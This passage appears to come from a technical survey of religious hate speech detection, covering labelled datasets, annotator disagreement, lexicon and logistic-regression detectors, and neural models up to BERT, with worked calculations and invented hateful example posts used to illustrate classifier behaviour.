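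Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) used a lexicon to find the 20,148 Twitter and Gab posts in *HateXplain*. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and chose its targets from a list. If most of them judged a post hateful or offensive, they also highlighted the words that justified the label. The majority label was "hateful" for 47% of the Gab posts but only 8% of the Twitter posts, so a detector could score fairly well by learning to recognise Gab's style. Agreement between the workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.46, and the team excluded from its analysis 919 posts that received three different labels.

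The list of targets included Buddhists, Christians, Hindus, Muslims and Jews. The team kept a target only if at least two of the three annotators had chosen it for at least 100 posts, and of these five groups only Muslims and Jews passed. Both were among the three most common targets of hatred, along with Africans. The most frequently highlighted words in hateful posts were "moslems", a slur for Jews and a slur for Black people, and about 30% of hateful posts contain them.

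*Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2022) presents 27,665 posts from Gab, each labelled by at least three people. The labels cover dehumanising and violent speech, and the kind of group attacked.

For the Measuring Hate Speech collection, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues had 11,143 American crowd workers rate 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The workers answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting, dehumanising or supportive of genocide, instead of giving it a single yes-or-no label. The data also records whom each comment targets, and *Rating the Raters* (2026) lists religion among the main target categories.

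| Collection | Posts | Labels | Annotators per post | Record of religious targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta and colleagues | 80,000 | Abusive, hateful, normal, spam | 5 | None |
| Mathew and colleagues | 20,148 | Hateful, offensive, normal | 3 | Muslims and Jews, after filtering |
| *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* | 27,665 | Hate-based rhetoric, with subtypes | 3 or more | Labels for targeted groups |
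| Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues | 50,070 | Ten ratings, combined into a score | Varies | Religion is a target category |

### Datasets on antisemitism

The best-documented English dataset on a single religious group comes from Indiana University's Institute for the Study of Contemporary Antisemitism. The first version, released in 2023, had 6,941 tweets. The third, *Antisemitism on Twitter* (2024), has 11,311 tweets from January 2019 to April 2023, of which 1,953 (17%) are labelled antisemitic. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) reports the same number of antisemitic tweets but a total of 11,315.

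To build the first version, the team searched an archive containing a tenth of all tweets for four terms. They took a random sample of the results and kept the tweets that were in English and still online. Excluding tweets that were no longer online probably removed some of the worst abuse, because Twitter or the users who posted it had already deleted it.

Two trained annotators then looked at each tweet on Twitter itself, with its images, links and replies. They rated it on a scale from "confident antisemitic" to "confident not antisemitic", with a "don't know" option. Anyone who chose an antisemitic rating had to say which section of the IHRA definition applied. Annotators could tick a box to record that they personally disagreed with the result, which made it easier to apply the definition strictly. Agreement at this stage, measured by kappa, was 0.66. The pairs then discussed their disagreements,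 resolved almost all of them and dropped the tweets they still disagreed on.

| Search term | Tweets | Antisemitic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jews" | 6,365 | 725 | 11% |
| "Israel" | 4,134 | 664 | 16% |
| "ZioNazi" | 529 | 467 | 88% |
| A slur for Jews | 283 | 97 | 34% |
| All | 11,311 | 1,953 | 17% |

Many tweets containing the slur in the fourth row objected to its use, so only a third were antisemitic. The two searches for abusive terms supplied 7% of the tweets but 29% of the antisemitic ones. Without them, the antisemitic share would be 13%. The share also depends on when the tweets were posted. In the first version, 19.6% of the tweets found with "Jews" were antisemitic for May to August 2021, when fighting broke out between Israel and Hamas, compared with 5.6% for the following four months.

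*A German Language Labeled Dataset of Tweets* (2023) applies much the same method to 8,048 tweets containing "Juden" (Jews) or "Israel". Only 335 (4%) were antisemitic, which leaves few examples for training a German detector.

For *Codes, Patterns and Shapes of Contemporary Online Antisemitism and Conspiracy Narratives*, Steffen, Mihaljević and colleagues (2023) selected 133 German-language Telegram channels known for conspiracy theories or antisemitism about the COVID-19 pandemic. They drew messages at random from each channel instead of searching by keyword, because they wanted to include antisemitism that never mentions Jews. They then removed near-duplicates and very short texts. The final dataset has 3,663 messages from March 2020 to December 2021. About 14% are antisemitic and 36% contain conspiracy theories.

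The team started from the IHRA definition but found it needed additions. One was "encoded" antisemitism, such as talk of a "New World Order". Another was using Holocaust victims for political purposes, as when opponents of mask rules compared masks to the yellow star the Nazis forced Jews to wear. Almost 60% of the antisemitic messages were encoded, so a search for "Jews" would have missed many of them.

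The Indiana team measured agreement before discussing their differences, so it is unfair to them to compare their kappa of 0.66 for antisemitism with the 0.84 that Steffen and colleagues report. Steffen's annotators had already discussed conflicting examples in a workshop before two of them labelled each of the 445 texts used to calculate kappa. They also knew that the channels had been chosen for their extreme content, and some said that this influenced how they read a message.

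### Other religions and languages

Labelled examples of anti-Muslim hatred mostly come from collections that cover several targets of hatred, such as HateXplain and Ramponi and colleagues' tweets. The 2,000 Reddit comments that Aldreabi and Blackburn labelled are an exception. Searching for "Islam" may turn up little hatred. *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?* (2019) cites an analysis of English tweets that mentioned Islam after the Paris attacks of 2015, in which 17% were hateful towards Muslims and 61% were positive about Islam.

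Arabic has several datasets with religious labels, including the one by Albadi and colleagues. *Arabic hate speech detection using deep learning* describes another, which has 5,340 tweets and a separate class for religious hatred. The paper also notes that Arabic datasets are often small and cover few dialects. For *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022), researchers searched for several religious groups and collected 500 Arabic videos for each. The group searched for was usually the one attacked most, but in the videos collected for Sunnis the main target was the Shia.

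*The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021) covers several South Asian languages and has a "communal" label for comments that target someone's real or presumed religion. In one example, written in Hindi in Latin letters, the commenter asks why Hindus are not allowed to survive wherever there are many Muslims. Another comment targets Christians in tribal communities. The label also covers attacks on beliefs and practices, so it is broader than Meta's policy or the British definition.

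*HP-BERT* (2025), a paper on hatred of Hindus on social media, includes marriages between Hindu girls and Muslim men in its historical background as one of the causes of Hindu decline in Pakistan and Bangladesh. Anti-Muslim propaganda in India often accuses Muslim men of using marriage to convert Hindu women. One team could therefore label a post about such marriages as a complaint about the treatment of Hindus, while another labels it as hatred of Muslims.

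None of the collections described here focuses on hatred of Christians, Buddhists, Sikhs, Ahmadis or Bahá'ís. Ramponi and colleagues' data includes a few hundred anti-Christian tweets, and HateXplain dropped Christians, Hindus and Buddhists as targets because it had too few attacks on them. English has by far the most datasets, with Italian and German well behind. Even in languages with some data, the labels may be less detailed. *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds highlighted words like those in HateXplain for Hindi and Telugu, to its authors' knowledge the first hate speech data of this kind in either language.

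### Disagreement that is not error

Some disagreements between annotators come from mistakes. The Indiana annotators blamed theirs on tiredness, missing context and overlooked details, and usually settled them with a short discussion. Other disagreements persist because people have different reasons for calling something hateful. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) draws on interviews with seven researchers who had experienced or studied online hate speech. The cues they mentioned included a post's speaker, target, content, context, impact, intention and style. Two annotators can therefore both read a post correctly but label it differently if one cares most about intention and the other about impact.

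Annotators in Steffen and colleagues' workshop disagreed about how to label some messages. One message called pandemic rules fascist. Some annotators argued that Germans commonly use "fascism" to mean Nazi rule, so the message trivialised the Holocaust. Others replied that the word has several meanings. They also disagreed about messages on Israeli politics that contained nothing antisemitic in themselves. Some annotators thought it revealing that the channels that posted them were discussing Israel at all.

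Annotators' identities and beliefs also affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that American annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. The study was about race, so it is only indirect evidence about religion, but attitudes to Muslims or Jews probably have a similar effect.

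Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues built such differences into their measurements with a Rasch model, a statistical method developed for tests. For each of the ten questions, the model predicts how likely an annotator is to choose one answer over the next milder one:

log(probability of the answer / probability of the next milder answer) = θ − δ − α − τ.

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is how hard it is for comments to score high on the question, α is the annotator's severity, and τ is the extra difficulty of reaching that answer. A higher α means the annotator needs a more hateful comment before giving a high rating. If a question has two answers and θ − δ − τ is 1 for a comment, an annotator with an α of −1 has an 88% chance of choosing the more hateful answer, and one with an α of 2 has a 27% chance. If they disagree, their different α values can account for it, and the comment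 still gets a single score.

To compare annotators, the team gave everyone some comments from a shared reference set. Each annotator gets a single α, an estimate of how readily they see hatred, for all comments. This is a weakness when studying religious hatred, because someone who is quick to notice antisemitism but tolerant of anti-Muslim abuse would appear average. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) avoids this with a version of the method that separately estimates each annotator's readiness to see hatred for each of eight social groups.

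### One label or all the votes?

Most datasets reduce annotators' votes to one label per post. Wang and colleagues count 48 that use a simple majority and 27 that bring in extra annotators. Another eight used meetings to settle disagreements, and nine discarded the disputed posts.

A single label is easiest to justify when annotators are applying a written rule. A platform has to either remove a post or leave it up, and it should treat similar posts alike. If one annotator misread a tweet, keeping that vote only adds noise. A single label also makes precision, recall and F1 easy to calculate.

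The main objection to majority voting is that it can overrule the people best placed to recognise an attack. If 2% of a crowd belongs to the targeted religion and three people picked at random from the crowd label each post, members of that religion will be in the majority on only about one post in 850. Majority labels also omit how close the vote was. In Founta and colleagues' data, the winning label had only two of the five votes for about 7.5% of tweets, yet a detector trained on the final labels would treat these the same as unanimous ones. Discarding disputed posts instead makes the test set easier than the posts a detector will face in use.

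Every annotator's vote is worth keeping, even though the votes can be hard to use. With all of them, a platform can still take the majority and a researcher can examine the disputed posts separately, but neither can recover what the annotators disagreed about from the final label alone. Three votes are too few to distinguish a real division of opinion from one careless worker. A vote from a member of the targeted group isn't automatically right either, since Jews disagree among themselves about speech on Israel, and Muslims about criticism of Islam. Someone must still decide whose view counts when a post is removed.

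## How far do word lists and word-counting classifiers get?

Lexicon detectors and word-counting classifiers both score a post by adding up weights for its words. The results in this section date from 2012 to 2019, and neural networks and LLMs have since overtaken both methods. The results still show how much of the task a detector can do using words almost in isolation.

### Adding up the words on a list

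A lexicon detector scores a post with the formula

score = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + …,

where each n is the number of times a listed term occurs in the post and each w is the weight of that term. The detector flags the post if the score reaches a threshold. If every weight is 1 and the threshold is 1, it flags any post that contains any listed term, as a simple swear-word filter does.

Suppose an analyst gives "vermin" a weight of 3 and "invaders" and "deport" a weight of 2 each, and the detector flags any post that scores 3 or more. It flags "Deport the invaders", which scores 4, but also "the inspector found no vermin in the mosque kitchen", which scores 3. It misses "Muslims are a disease", which scores 0. Adding "disease" to the list would catch that post, along with many harmless ones about medicine.

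Setting weights by hand requires no labelled posts, which helps in languages that have none. With labelled posts, a developer can calculate the weights instead:

weight = ln(share of hateful posts containing the word / share of harmless posts containing it).

A word found in 3% of hateful posts and 0.3% of harmless ones gets a weight of ln(10), or about 2.3. A word equally common in both gets 0, and a word more common in harmless posts gets a negative weight. A word that appears only in hateful posts would get an infinite weight, even if it appeared just once, so developers drop such words or adjust the counts.

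*Detecting Hate Speech on the World Wide Web* (Warner and Hirschberg, 2012) used weights of this kind in an early antisemitism classifier. The researchers took paragraphs containing words such as "jewish", "zionist" and "holocaust" from websites that the American Jewish Congress had identified as offensive, and three annotators labelled 1,000 of them. The researchers weighted words and short patterns by how often they occurred in antisemitic and other paragraphs, then passed the weights to a support vector machine, which fits the boundary that best separates two classes.

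Their best model used only 13 words, all associated with antisemitism. The strongest was "television", which featured in many of the conspiracy theories on these sites. The model had a precision of 68%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of 0.63. Its accuracy was 94%, but a program that never flagged anything would have reached 91%. A larger model with 3,537 features, including phrases and parts of speech, had an F1 of only 0.47.

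These results depended heavily on the labels. One researcher had corrected what looked like annotators' mistakes, which raised the share of antisemitic paragraphs from about 6% to 9%. On the uncorrected majority labels, the same 13-word design had a recall of 7% and an F1 of 0.12. The sites also rarely used slurs, and many of their antisemitic texts read like scientific essays, so a word list has little to match.

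Researchers have also used word lists to measure trends without training a classifier. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) published a study of sectarian language online during the wars in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. According to *Twitter Wars*, a summary by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), the study covered over 7 million Arabic tweets with anti-Shia, anti-Sunni or counter-sectarian keywords, sent between February and August 2015. The number of sectarian tweets rose after violent events and generally fell back soon after. A keyword count can show such a rise even if many of the matches are harmless, as long as the harmless share stays about the same. This may not hold after an attack, when more people may quote a slur to report or condemn it.

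### Hatebase and the tweets it found

Hatebase was a public database of hateful terms run by the Sentinel Project, a non-profit that works to prevent mass atrocities. Hatebase's *The Platform* describes a vocabulary based on nationality, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and class, with data for more than 95 languages and 175 countries. Volunteers contributed through the Citizen Linguist Lab, according to an interview with the project's coordinator in the Internet Health Report (2022). Humanitarian groups, government agencies, researchers and content moderators used the data for almost a decade.

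The organisation retired Hatebase in 2022. It deleted the user data, stopped supporting the API that other programs used to fetch terms, and left the website online as an archive. A detector that still relies on a saved copy will miss coded terms coined since then, like those that *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) examines.

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) ran the best-known test of the Hatebase list in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They searched Twitter for its terms, found 33,458 users, and collected 85.4 million tweets from those users' timelines. They then drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. At least three crowd workers labelled each one as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers told the workers that hate speech is language that expresses hatred towards a group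 or is meant to degrade, humiliate or insult its members, and that a word could be highly offensive without making a tweet hateful.

The final dataset has 24,802 tweets with a majority label, of which about 5% are hate speech, 76% offensive and 17% neither. The workers unanimously called only 1.3% hateful. Every tweet in the sample contained a Hatebase term, so a detector that flagged every match would have had about 5% precision. Some false matches came from listed words such as "bird" and "charlie", which people seldom use hatefully. Davidson and colleagues released a shorter list and recommended that anyone who must use a lexicon choose a small, precise one over a large one with higher recall.

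### From word counts to a probability

Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on the labelled tweets instead of relying on the list. It used n-grams, TF-IDF and logistic regression, a standard combination at the time.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters. "Muslims are vermin" contains three single words (unigrams), two pairs (bigrams) and one triple (trigram). Character n-grams break words into fragments, so a deliberate misspelling such as "v3rmin" still shares the fragment "rmin" with the original.

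TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", gives more weight to terms that appear in few posts. In its basic form,

value = times the term occurs in the post × ln(number of posts / number of posts containing the term).

In a collection of 10,000 posts, a word that appears in 9,000 of them gets a weight of about 0.1 per occurrence, while a word that appears in only 20 gets 6.2. Rare words therefore count for more, whether or not they are hateful.

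Logistic regression multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds the results to a fixed number called the bias. It then converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a classifier uses plain word counts instead of TF-IDF values. Its bias is −2.0, and its weights are 0.9 for "Muslims", 2.6 for "vermin", −1.2 for "welcome" and 0 for all other words.

| Post | z | Score |
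|---|---|---|
| "Muslims are vermin" | −2.0 + 0.9 + 2.6 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| "Muslims are welcome" | −2.0 + 0.9 − 1.2 = −2.3 | 0.09 |
| "Muslims are not vermin" | −2.0 + 0.9 + 2.6 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| "Muslims are a disease" | −2.0 + 0.9 = −1.1 | 0.25 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier gets the first two posts right and the last two wrong. Bigrams can help with the third. If "not vermin" had a weight of −3.0, the post's score would fall to 0.18. But the classifier would need enough training posts containing "not vermin" to learn that weight, and a longer denial such as "nobody should call Muslims vermin" would still score 0.82. The classifier gets the fourth post wrong because the training data gave "disease" no weight.

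Training usually starts with all the weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts them to fit the labels. For example, the classifier above gives "Muslims are vermin" a score of 0.82. If annotators labelled the post hateful, the target is 1 and the error is 0.18. A training step might add a tenth of that error to the weight of every word in the post, raising "vermin" from 2.6 to 2.618. The weight of "Muslims" would rise by the same amount, which is how a group's name can become evidence of hatred. Most developers also use regularisation, which penalises large weights so that a word seen only a few times cannot dominate the score.

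The resulting classifier is easy to inspect. If "vermin" has a weight of 2.6, each occurrence multiplies the odds of a hateful label by e^2.6, or about 13, if the rest of the post stays the same. A developer can list the words with the largest weights and see why the program flagged a post.

### A high overall score and a low score on hate

Davidson and colleagues used TF-IDF values for unigrams, bigrams and trigrams, along with parts of speech, readability, sentiment, tweet length, and counts of hashtags, mentions, retweets and links. They chose logistic regression after comparing it with naive Bayes, decision trees, random forests and support vector machines. They trained one classifier for each of the three labels and gave each tweet the label with the highest score.

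| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three classes together | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hate speech only | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

The F1 for hate speech is calculated from the reported precision and recall. For every 100 hateful tweets, the classifier found 61 and also flagged about 78 tweets that were not hateful.

The overall figures, including the recall of 0.90, must give larger classes more weight. If each class counted equally, a recall of 0.61 on hate speech would keep the average at or below 0.87, even with perfect recall on the other two classes. Hate speech made up about a twentieth of the tweets, so a classifier that missed all of it but matched this one on the rest would still have had an overall recall of about 0.87. The 0.90 therefore mostly measures how well the classifier recognised offensive language.

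Even the lower scores may be too high. The researchers held back a tenth of the tweets while choosing a model, but then trained the final version on the whole dataset and used it to label those same tweets. If the published scores come from that last step, the classifier was tested on tweets it had been trained on. The recall score also covers only hateful tweets that contained a Hatebase term, because every tweet in the sample contained one.

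Two of the errors involved religion. One tweet abused and threatened a user as a Jew and ended with "Heil Hitler", but the classifier labelled it offensive rather than hateful, by a small margin. Another said that anyone who was not an Anglo-Saxon Protestant had no right to be alive in the United States, and the classifier labelled it neither hateful nor offensive. Neither tweet contained the words most strongly associated with hate in the training data, which were mainly racist and homophobic slurs. The classifier was more reliable on common forms of hatred than on rare ones, so a good score on a general collection is weak evidence that a detector can find attacks on a religious group.

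### Three methods on the same Arabic tweets

In *Are they Our Brothers?*, Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra (2018) compared lexicons, n-gram classifiers and a neural network on tweets about religion. In November 2017 they collected 6,000 Arabic tweets, 1,000 for each of six groups, using neutral names for the groups. Crowd workers labelled the tweets with 81% agreement. The paper defined religious hatred as speech that was insulting, offensive or hurtful and was also intended to incite hatred, discrimination or violence against people for their beliefs or lack of them.

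The workers labelled 42.1% of the tweets hateful, 51.5% not hateful and 6.4% unrelated. *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?*, by the same team, breaks down the hateful tweets by group:

| Group | Hateful share of its 1,000 tweets |
|---|---|
| Jews | 59.8% |
| Atheists | 56.4% |
| Shia | 49.5% |
| Christians | 36.1% |
| Sunnis | 11.6% |
| Muslims | 2.4% |

These shares add up to 2,158 of the 2,526 tweets. The other 368 probably attacked a different group from the one searched for.

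The researchers built three lexicons from the labelled tweets, each using a different statistic to score how strongly a word indicated hatred. The first was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label appear in the same tweet to how often they would by chance. Subtracting a word's PMI with the harmless label from its PMI with the hateful label gives the log ratio described earlier. The second was the chi-square statistic, which measures the strength of the evidence that a word and a label are related. The third was bi-normal separation, which takes the share of hateful tweets that contain the word and the share of harmless tweets that do, converts each to a position on a bell curve, and measures the distance between them.

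The choice of statistic matters because words differ in how common they are. The example below assumes 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless tweets.

| | Rare word | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets containing it | 30 | 300 |
| Harmless tweets containing it | 3 | 30 |
| Log ratio | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Chi-square | 22 | 265 |
| Bi-normal separation | 0.87 | 1.36 |

Both words are ten times as common in hateful tweets as in other tweets, so the log ratio gives them the same score. Chi-square scores the more common word much higher because there is much more evidence about it, and bi-normal separation falls between these two measures.

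The n-gram detectors were a logistic regression and a support vector machine, which the team trained on character n-grams, fragments of one to four letters. These fragments are useful in Arabic because prefixes and suffixes carry much of the grammar and spelling varies between dialects. The neural network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads the words in order and updates a set of numbers after each one, keeping some information from earlier words and discarding the rest. It started with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how words are used. Other researchers had trained these vectors on about 67 million Arabic tweets.

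The team tested the detectors on 600 new tweets from January 2018. The GRU had an accuracy of 0.79 and a ROC AUC of 0.84, according to the summary in *Arabic Hate Speech Identification and Masking in Social Media* (2025). Jahan and Oussalah list its precision as 0.76, recall as 0.78 and F1 as 0.77. No lexicon or n-gram detector had a higher precision or F1. Adding information about the user, the time and the content of the tweet raised the GRU's recall to 0.84 but did not improve its precision or F1.

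In *ARHNet*, Ghosh Chowdhury, Didolkar and colleagues (2019) later rebuilt the n-gram and GRU detectors. By then they could retrieve only 3,950 of the 5,570 tweets in the released dataset, 43% of them hateful.

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, character n-grams | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Support vector machine, character n-grams | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
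| GRU | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 0.60 on this data, so the n-gram classifiers had learned something useful. The GRU had a small lead because it found more of the hateful tweets, though it also wrongly flagged more of the others. Its ROC AUC was only 0.02 higher, so much of the difference in precision and recall may reflect the detectors' decision thresholds. Reading words in order added little here, perhaps because a few thousand tweets are too few for a network to learn much about word order.

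The team also tried networks that used information about who followed or retweeted whom. The best F1 rose only from 0.77 to 0.78.

Later work on Arabic mostly uses encoder models. In *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025), Zaghouani and Biswas labelled 10,000 tweets for offensive content and for targets including religion. Their best model, AraBERTv2, had a micro-F1 of 0.79, which is not comparable with the GRU's F1 of 0.77.

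### Weak and strong Islamophobia

The detectors above mostly classify posts as hateful or not. In *Detecting weak and strong Islamophobic hate speech on social media*, Vidgen and Yasseri also distinguished between degrees of hatefulness. They defined strong Islamophobia as explicit negativity about all Muslims, such as calling them barbarians or demanding their exclusion from the UK. Weak Islamophobia covers subtler negativity about all Muslims, such as calling them "different", and explicit negativity about some of them. Sharing a news story about a terrorist attack and stressing that the attacker was Muslim also counts as weak.

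Three experts labelled 4,000 tweets as strongly Islamophobic, weakly Islamophobic or neither. The tweets came from far-right accounts, people who mentioned those accounts, and followers of British political parties. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.91 for strong Islamophobia but 0.74 for weak. To give the three classes similar sizes, the researchers kept all 410 strongly and 484 weakly Islamophobic tweets, but only 447 of the 3,106 others.

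They first compared ways of turning a tweet into numbers, using naive Bayes as the classifier each time.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Which words are present | 30.1% |
| 50 other features, such as sentiment, swear words and named places | 50.0% |
| Words and the other features | 30.4% |
| Word vectors trained on 2 billion general tweets | 63.2% |
| Word vectors trained on the team's 140 million tweets | 69.1% |
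| The team's word vectors and the other features | 65.2% |

A program that called every tweet "weak" would have scored 36%, so the word-only model did worse than a constant guess. That suggests a problem with how naive Bayes handled the input, not evidence against word counts in general. The comparison between the two sets of word vectors is more informative. The smaller collection gave better results, probably because its users discussed the same people and events as the labelled tweets.

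With the team's word vectors, a support vector machine reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for a simple neural network and 69.1% for logistic regression. The final version added six features, including the number of mosques mentioned, and reached 74.6% accuracy and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.74 in cross-validation.

The researchers then ran it on 109,488 tweets that 45 far-right accounts posted in 2017. To check the results, the experts labelled 100 tweets from each predicted class without seeing the predictions.

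| Experts' label | Predicted none | Predicted weak | Predicted strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 22 | 4 |
| Weak | 8 | 68 | 23 |
| Strong | 1 | 10 | 73 |

The classifier correctly labelled 232 of the 300 tweets, or 77.3%. Of the 68 errors, 63 were between neighbouring classes and only five were between strong Islamophobia and none. Some tweets with no Islamophobia attacked other groups, such as immigrants, in similar language. The training data included tweets from the same 45 accounts, so this test shows how well the classifier worked on new tweets from users already in its training data.

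The equal samples also give the three classes the wrong proportions. The classifier had put 57,630 tweets in the "none" class, 36,963 in "weak" and 14,895 in "strong". Scaling the experts' labels to those class sizes gives about 61,200, 33,200 and 15,100. The estimate for strong Islamophobia is close to the classifier's count because its errors nearly cancel out. About 4,000 tweets in the "strong" class did not belong there, and about 4,300 strong tweets were in the other two. The classifier could therefore give a reasonable total while being wrong about more than a quarter of the tweets it labelled strong. Those errors would matter much more to a platform that penalised users for these tweets than to a researcher who wanted the total.

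### What lists and linear models still do

In 2025 and 2026, word lists mainly serve to find posts for another program or a person to judge, as in Wiedemann and Wehrend's study. *The Rhetoric of Atrocity*, a dissertation on ethnic hatred in Ethiopia's Tigray conflict, collected tweets with a specialised lexicon and then fine-tuned HateBERT, an encoder model, to sort them into ten categories. The list can be fairly imprecise because the second stage can reject harmless matches, but that stage cannot recover hateful posts that the list missed.

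Analysts also use short lists to track a particular expression. *Jew as a Slur* (2026), a report by CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors antisemitism online, examines the use of "Jew" as an insult in Arabic. CyberWell found no examples on YouTube while collecting its data. It says the phrase may be less common there, or YouTube may be better at preventing and removing it. A search for the phrase cannot distinguish between these explanations, and analysts can infer little from its absence about other antisemitism on the site.

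Glossaries help people interpret what a search finds. ISD's *Online Othering* (2026), a study of religious and sectarian intolerance in Jordan, explains terms such as "Majus", an old Arabic word for Zoroastrians that was originally neutral but can now be derogatory. A classifier that gives "Majus" a fixed weight would score the word the same in a history lesson and a sectarian insult, but an analyst who knows both meanings can tell them apart. The study also has a category for "edge cases", which demean or insult a group without reaching the study's threshold for hate speech.

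Linear classifiers are now used mainly as baselines, the simple methods that a new model has to beat. *CUET_Zahra_Duo@Mahed 2025* (Alam, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in three languages in which an LLM, Qwen 2.5 72B, outperformed the other methods, including a support vector machine with TF-IDF. Some developers still use logistic regression on its own, particularly where labelled data or computing power is scarce, because it trains in seconds on an ordinary computer and its weights can be inspected. Others combine its predictions with those of an encoder model.

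## What do neural networks trained on labelled posts add?

A classifier that counts single words gives the same score to any two posts made of the same words. Neural networks can tell such posts apart because they use word order, and most also start with knowledge of language learned from unlabelled text. On Albadi and colleagues' Arabic tweets, a recurrent network did only slightly better than a classifier based on word fragments. Encoder models such as BERT have brought larger improvements, though their size depends on the data.

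### Two posts with the same words

Take two invented posts:

- Post A: "Bigots are vermin, Muslims are not"
- Post B: "Muslims are vermin, bigots are not"

A network first replaces each word with a list of numbers, often 300, called a word vector or embedding. One common way to learn embeddings is to predict each word in a large body of text from the words around it. "Vermin" and "cockroaches" appear in similar surroundings, so they get similar numbers. A classifier can then treat "cockroaches" as a warning sign even if only "vermin" appears in its labelled posts. Embeddings still do not solve the problem of word order, because the average of the six embeddings is the same for both posts.

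A recurrent network updates its numbers, or state, after each word. In a toy version, the state is a single number that starts at 0. At each word the network halves the state, then adds 1 for "Muslims", −1 for "bigots" and 0 for anything else. The final state is 0.22 for post A and −0.22 for post B, whereas simply adding up the word values gives 0 for both. Real networks learn their own update rule and have a larger state, with 240 numbers in the GRU that Ghosh Chowdhury and colleagues rebuilt. A GRU updates each number as follows:

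new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate.

The network calculates the candidate and z from the current word and the old state, with z between 0 and 1. When z is close to 0, the state hardly changes, so the network can retain information about "Muslims" across several unimportant words. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) works similarly but has a separate memory.

A convolutional network slides filters along the post, each covering a few words at a time. A three-word filter might learn to give a high value to "Muslims are vermin", which occurs in post B but not in post A. The network keeps each filter's highest value, wherever it occurred in the post. Because filters work on embeddings, this one would also give a fairly high value to "Muslims are cockroaches". It would miss "Muslims, whatever the papers say, are vermin" because the important words are too far apart.

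Transformer encoders such as BERT avoid this limit by comparing every word with every other word. For each word, the network scores how relevant all the words in the post are, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a word = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all words.

Suppose the scores for "vermin" in post B are 3 for "Muslims", 1 for "bigots" and 0 for each of the other four words. "Muslims" then has a weight of 0.75 and "bigots" 0.10. The network uses these weights to average the words' numbers, so the new representation of "vermin" contains a lot of information about "Muslims". In post A, "bigots" would have the larger weight if the network had learned to connect "vermin" with the noun before it. BERT makes this possible by adding numbers that represent each word's position to the word's embedding. Without these position numbers, "vermin" would have the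 same representation in both posts.

This weighting is called attention. The standard small version of BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 sets of attention weights, and about 110 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. BERT puts a marker at the start of every post. By the last layer, the marker's numbers represent the whole post, and a classifier can use them to predict a label.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

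BERT's developers first trained it on unlabelled text, a stage called pretraining. The program hides about 15% of the words and the network learns to predict them from the rest, which teaches it a good deal about grammar and meaning. *A BERT-Based Transfer Learning Approach for Hate Speech Detection* (2019), an early use of BERT for this task, started from a version pretrained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books.

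Fine-tuning comes next. Developers add a small layer that turns the marker's numbers into a score between 0 and 1, then train the network on labelled posts. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)].

Here p is the score, and y is 1 for a post that annotators called hateful and 0 for a harmless one. A hateful post with a score of 0.82 has a loss of 0.20, and one with a score of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, so the second adds about seven times as much to the total. With three or more labels, the loss is −ln of the probability given to the correct one. After each batch of posts, the program calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss.

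Training adjusts a pretrained network in small steps to preserve what it learned in pretraining. The learning rate sets the size of these steps. Mathew and colleagues used a rate of 0.00002 for BERT and 0.001 for their other networks. They tested how well four designs classified HateXplain posts as hateful, offensive or normal.

| Network | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, reading in both directions | 0.595 | 0.575 | 0.767 |
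| Convolutional with GRU | 0.627 | 0.606 | 0.793 |
| Recurrent with attention | 0.621 | 0.614 | 0.795 |
| BERT | 0.690 | 0.674 | 0.843 |

The first three networks also started with embeddings learned from a huge collection of web text. BERT's lead must therefore come from its design and from pretraining the whole network, not just from learned word similarities.

According to *A comprehensive review on automatic hate speech detection* (Ramos, Batista and colleagues, 2024), a support vector machine won a 2019 contest in the SemEval series, but a year later all ten leading teams in OffensEval, a contest on offensive language, used BERT or a related model. The studies reviewed differed on whether convolutional networks or LSTMs were better.

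### Newer models against word counts

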